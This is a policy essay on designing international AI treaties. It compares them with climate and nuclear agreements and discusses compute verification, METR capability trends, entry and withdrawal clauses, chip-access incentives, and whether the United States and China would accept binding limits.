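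*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to the existence of alternatives to the banned chemicals. A company told not to build a more powerful model has no comparable substitute. An AI agreement would therefore have less of the domestic support that helped keep other countries in the Paris Agreement, and domestic interests could even push governments to leave.

### What inspectors can see

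Scher and colleagues argue that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on sales records, national police and whistleblowers.

Finding the chips does not reveal how dangerous a model is. Scholefield and colleagues note that slightly rewording a test can greatly change the result, and that testers cannot foresee every dangerous use. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which says current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Computation is easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

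Training computation becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues based their limit of 10²⁴ operations on the methods of mid-2025. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the limit would have had to drop to less than a quarter of its original level by December 2026 to remain equally strict.

They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable. The part of the treaty that is easiest to verify depends on this ban, which is much harder to verify because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it, and interviews and tips from insiders might not expose them.

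Pledge and review also needs reliable information, and many writers propose an AI equivalent of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, to provide it. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reports two objections: almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and researchers studying digital technologies often cannot obtain the data they need. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so an agreement might need a binding duty to disclose it even if every safety target remained voluntary.

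### Five-year plans for a fast technology

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force more than seven years after governments adopted it. The Paris Agreement did so much sooner, but its members renew their plans only every five years. AI is changing too fast for either timetable.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis handled uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The task lengths were much less certain than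 the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias in the trend.

At that pace, task length grows about tenfold in a year and roughly 100,000-fold over a five-year cycle. Nobody can safely project the trend that far, and longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger. But a safety plan that a government filed today could be badly out of date long before the next one was due.

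A binding treaty can quickly go out of date if every change requires new negotiations. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change the computation limits immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes and cite researchers who recommend updating thresholds as often as every couple of months.

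Companies revise their safety frameworks more often than governments revise climate plans, but they can loosen them as easily as tighten them. A rule that let members tighten their commitments quickly but required other members' consent to loosen them would keep much of this flexibility. It would also make members cautious about their first promises, since an overly strict limit would be hard to reverse.

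### Mixed designs

An agreement could make reporting and inspection binding but let developers set their own safety measures. For example, a developer might promise to stop training if a test shows that its model can design dangerous viruses. It would have to disclose the test results, and inspectors could check whether it stopped. This would keep developers from breaking their promises in secret, though they could still choose promises that are easy to keep.

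Such an agreement could continue if the United States left, because one country's duty to report need not depend on another's. But inspectors would lose their treaty access to many of the leading developers, and the reports would cover much less of the risk. If China left, American companies would probably object that they had to disclose information while their Chinese rivals did not. Strict confidentiality rules would weaken this objection, especially if a country that left also lost access to other members' reports.

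Entry-into-force thresholds can reassure countries that they will not be bound alone. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, China has 20 percent and everyone else has the remaining 20. A treaty that took effect only once its members held 85 percent could not begin without both the United States and China. Neither would have to restrain itself while the other stayed out, but each would have a veto and could demand concessions for joining.

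An entry threshold has no effect once the treaty is in force. Drafters could add a clause releasing everyone if the members' share later fell below 85 percent. In this example, an exit by either power would end the limits for all, so a power considering leaving would have to expect the other to race as well. Like the threat in Barrett's treaty of four countries, the clause might deter an exit, but it would make any exit that did happen much more damaging.

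In the example of the six developers, a release clause would have to be a strong deterrent to reduce the expected risk. Without the clause, one departure raises the yearly risk from 5.9 to 9.7 percent. With it, a departure raises the risk to 26.5 percent if all six then abandon the rules. If the chance of a departure were 50 percent without the clause, the clause would have to cut that chance below about 9 percent. A milder clause could let members relax some limits after an exit while keeping the duties to report and admit inspectors.

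Notice periods also trade off protecting those who stay against giving each member a way out. Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider began building one. Finke would include no right of withdrawal if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to take twelve months so that inspectors can make sure the departing country cannot build dangerous systems afterwards. It would have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. If it later tried to develop superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

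These terms might restrain a small country, but the United States and China are nuclear powers. Neither is likely to surrender its chips if it leaves, and a strike on either one's data centres could start a war. Under the draft, members would promise not to treat such action as a provocation, but a country that had left would no longer be bound. If either power left, the other would also be the only founding member remaining on the council. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could instead install devices letting each permanently shut down the other's chips, but both would have to accept this serious vulnerability before any dispute arose.

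A fourth approach is to reserve chips or markets for members. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe under which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and limit outsiders' access to key supplies. Scholefield and colleagues review another plan, in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

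These benefits have the most influence on countries that depend on members for chips or customers. If China left, losing access to American chips would be a weaker penalty because the United States already restricts their export to China. Offering to lift some restrictions might do more to attract China than threatening to impose new ones.

If the United States left, the remaining members would lose the support of the country whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would still have some leverage, but it depends on American military support, and Washington could threaten countries that joined a boycott, as it did over the shipping rules. Restricting access to their own markets would be a more practical sanction for the remaining members, particularly the European Union, which already regulates American AI products sold there.

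Separate agreements could limit the damage from any one exit. Cihon and colleagues discuss covering military AI with separate treaties on testing, liability and use, so that major powers could join some even if they rejected others. A country that left one would not automatically leave the rest. A government hostile to all of them could still withdraw from several at once, as the United States did from 66 international bodies.

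### Would either power accept binding limits?

The most obvious objection to a binding treaty is that neither the United States nor China would sign it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with emergency hotlines, then adding confidential reports on the most dangerous systems and advance notice of large training runs, and later verified limits. This sequence would let each country test whether the other's reports were reliable before giving up anything important.

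It could also take too long. Finke compares it with the ozone treaties, in which countries first agreed to do research and adopted binding controls later. AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did, so Finke would impose limits at the start and use the first five years to decide when to relax them. That solves the timing problem only if governments are alarmed enough to accept limits immediately.

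Nuclear history suggests that states' relative strength also matters. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China might therefore see a freeze as locking in that lead, while American critics might see it as giving the lead away.

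Inspections could expose company and military secrets. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons in 2001, partly because of concerns about proprietary information. Scher and colleagues propose barring inspectors from taking data out of a facility. But inspectors would still have supervised access to a developer's training code and data, which companies and intelligence agencies would find hard to accept.

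Monitoring chips and researchers could also give governments new tools of repression. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. Others can point out that the surveillance would begin at once to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

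The opposite complaint about flexible agreements is that a long list of members would make the public think governments had AI under control. A defender could answer that even a weak agreement can create the reporting systems and expert bodies that stricter rules would need. This answer is plausible only if members must disclose more than they do now. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that companies report harmful incidents, partly because voters and governments may accept strict limits only after seeing concrete harm.
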